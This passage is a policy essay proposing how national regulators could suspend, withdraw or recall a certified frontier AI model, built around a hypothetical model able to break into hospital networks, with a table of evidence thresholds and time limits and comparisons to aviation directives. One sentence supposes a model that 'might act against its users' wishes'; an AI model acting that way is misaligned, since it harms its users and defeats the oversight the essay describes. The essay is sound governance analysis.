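Suppose the United States has certified Alder's flagship model and Britain has validated the certificate. British testers then find that the model can break into hospital networks despite its safeguards. Britain suspends the model, but American officials consider the evidence weak, and other countries still permit it.

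Any authority with credible evidence should be able to act first within its own territory, as several did when they grounded the 737 MAX. But a British suspension would not stop attacks from abroad. Stopping those would require Alder to suspend the model everywhere, either voluntarily or on the US authority's orders.

A longer or broader suspension should require more evidence. The periods below are suggestions, except for the 42-day limit, which comes from the European cybersecurity scheme.

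| Action | Who may take it | Evidence | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency suspension in one country | That country's authority | One credible test result or incident that suggests severe harm | 7 days |
| Longer suspension in one country | The same authority | A second team, preferably from another country, has reproduced the result | 42 days in total |
| Worldwide suspension | The authority that certified the model, if it has power over the developer | Credible evidence for the first 7 days, then a reproduced result showing that the model adds substantially to existing dangers | 42 days in total |
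| Withdrawal | Each authority, for its own certificate | A full review in which the developer can respond | Until the model passes a new review |

Britain would send its evidence to the other authorities within 24 hours, and the United States would have to reply within the first seven days. It might reproduce the result, identify a mistake or explain why it accepts the risk. If the two still disagreed after 42 days, Britain could withdraw its own certificate and the United States could keep the model on sale.

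The seven-day limit would also make it harder for a government to use safety as an excuse to block a foreign competitor. A government could still withdraw its certificate, but would have to defend its reasons in a full review.

A different rule could apply when the certifying authority itself suspends a model. Under EASA's *Airworthiness Directives*, a directive from the country where an aircraft was designed normally takes effect in EASA's member states automatically unless EASA decides otherwise. The FAA reviews foreign directives before issuing its own. For AI models, the European approach is better in an emergency. If Britain had relied on American tests and the Americans suspended the model because they no longer trusted those tests, Britain should suspend it too unless it had independent evidence that the model was safe.

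The automatic suspension should end after 24 hours if the certifying authority has not shared its reasons. The US government gave no details when it forced Fable 5 offline in June, and other countries should not have to extend an unexplained order.

Sharing the evidence could be dangerous. European cybersecurity authorities tell one another about the effects of a flaw, but their reports normally leave out how to exploit it. That is enough information to warn other authorities and let them check whether similar products are vulnerable, but not to reproduce the result. A few testers with security clearance would need the full method before anyone extended a suspension.

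### What withdrawal can achieve

Withdrawing a hosted model can be very effective, because Alder and the cloud companies that run the model for it can each cut off access everywhere within hours. Blocking access from a single country is less effective, since users can disguise their location. Neither measure stops someone who has stolen the weights from using the model.

A sudden shutdown may also harm people who depend on the model. A regulator could let hospitals use a suspended model under supervision for a few days while they switch to another, just as airlines could fly faulty A320s to a workshop without passengers. This exception would be reasonable if the danger came from public access, but not if the model might act against its users' wishes.

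If Alder had published the weights, withdrawal would achieve much less. Authorities could order Alder to stop distributing them, ask hosting sites to remove them and forbid companies from selling services that use the model. Many law-abiding users would probably switch to something else. But criminals could keep their copies, and Alder could not force anyone to install a safer version. The European Commission can order a recall under the AI Act, but recalling published weights would mainly limit further distribution.

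Supervision would also have to cover derivative models. Under the European cybersecurity scheme, if a certified component may have a flaw, its manufacturer must warn the holders of certificates for products that depend on it. Alder might likewise have to warn companies known to have built on its weights, while authorities helped hospitals and other likely targets fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

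Since most of these powers work only while a model is hosted, a regulator could require a developer to offer a powerful model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. Problems would then have time to appear while the developer could still switch the model off. Some universities and small developers can't afford to host a large model for the public, so a government that imposed this delay might have to help pay for the hosting.
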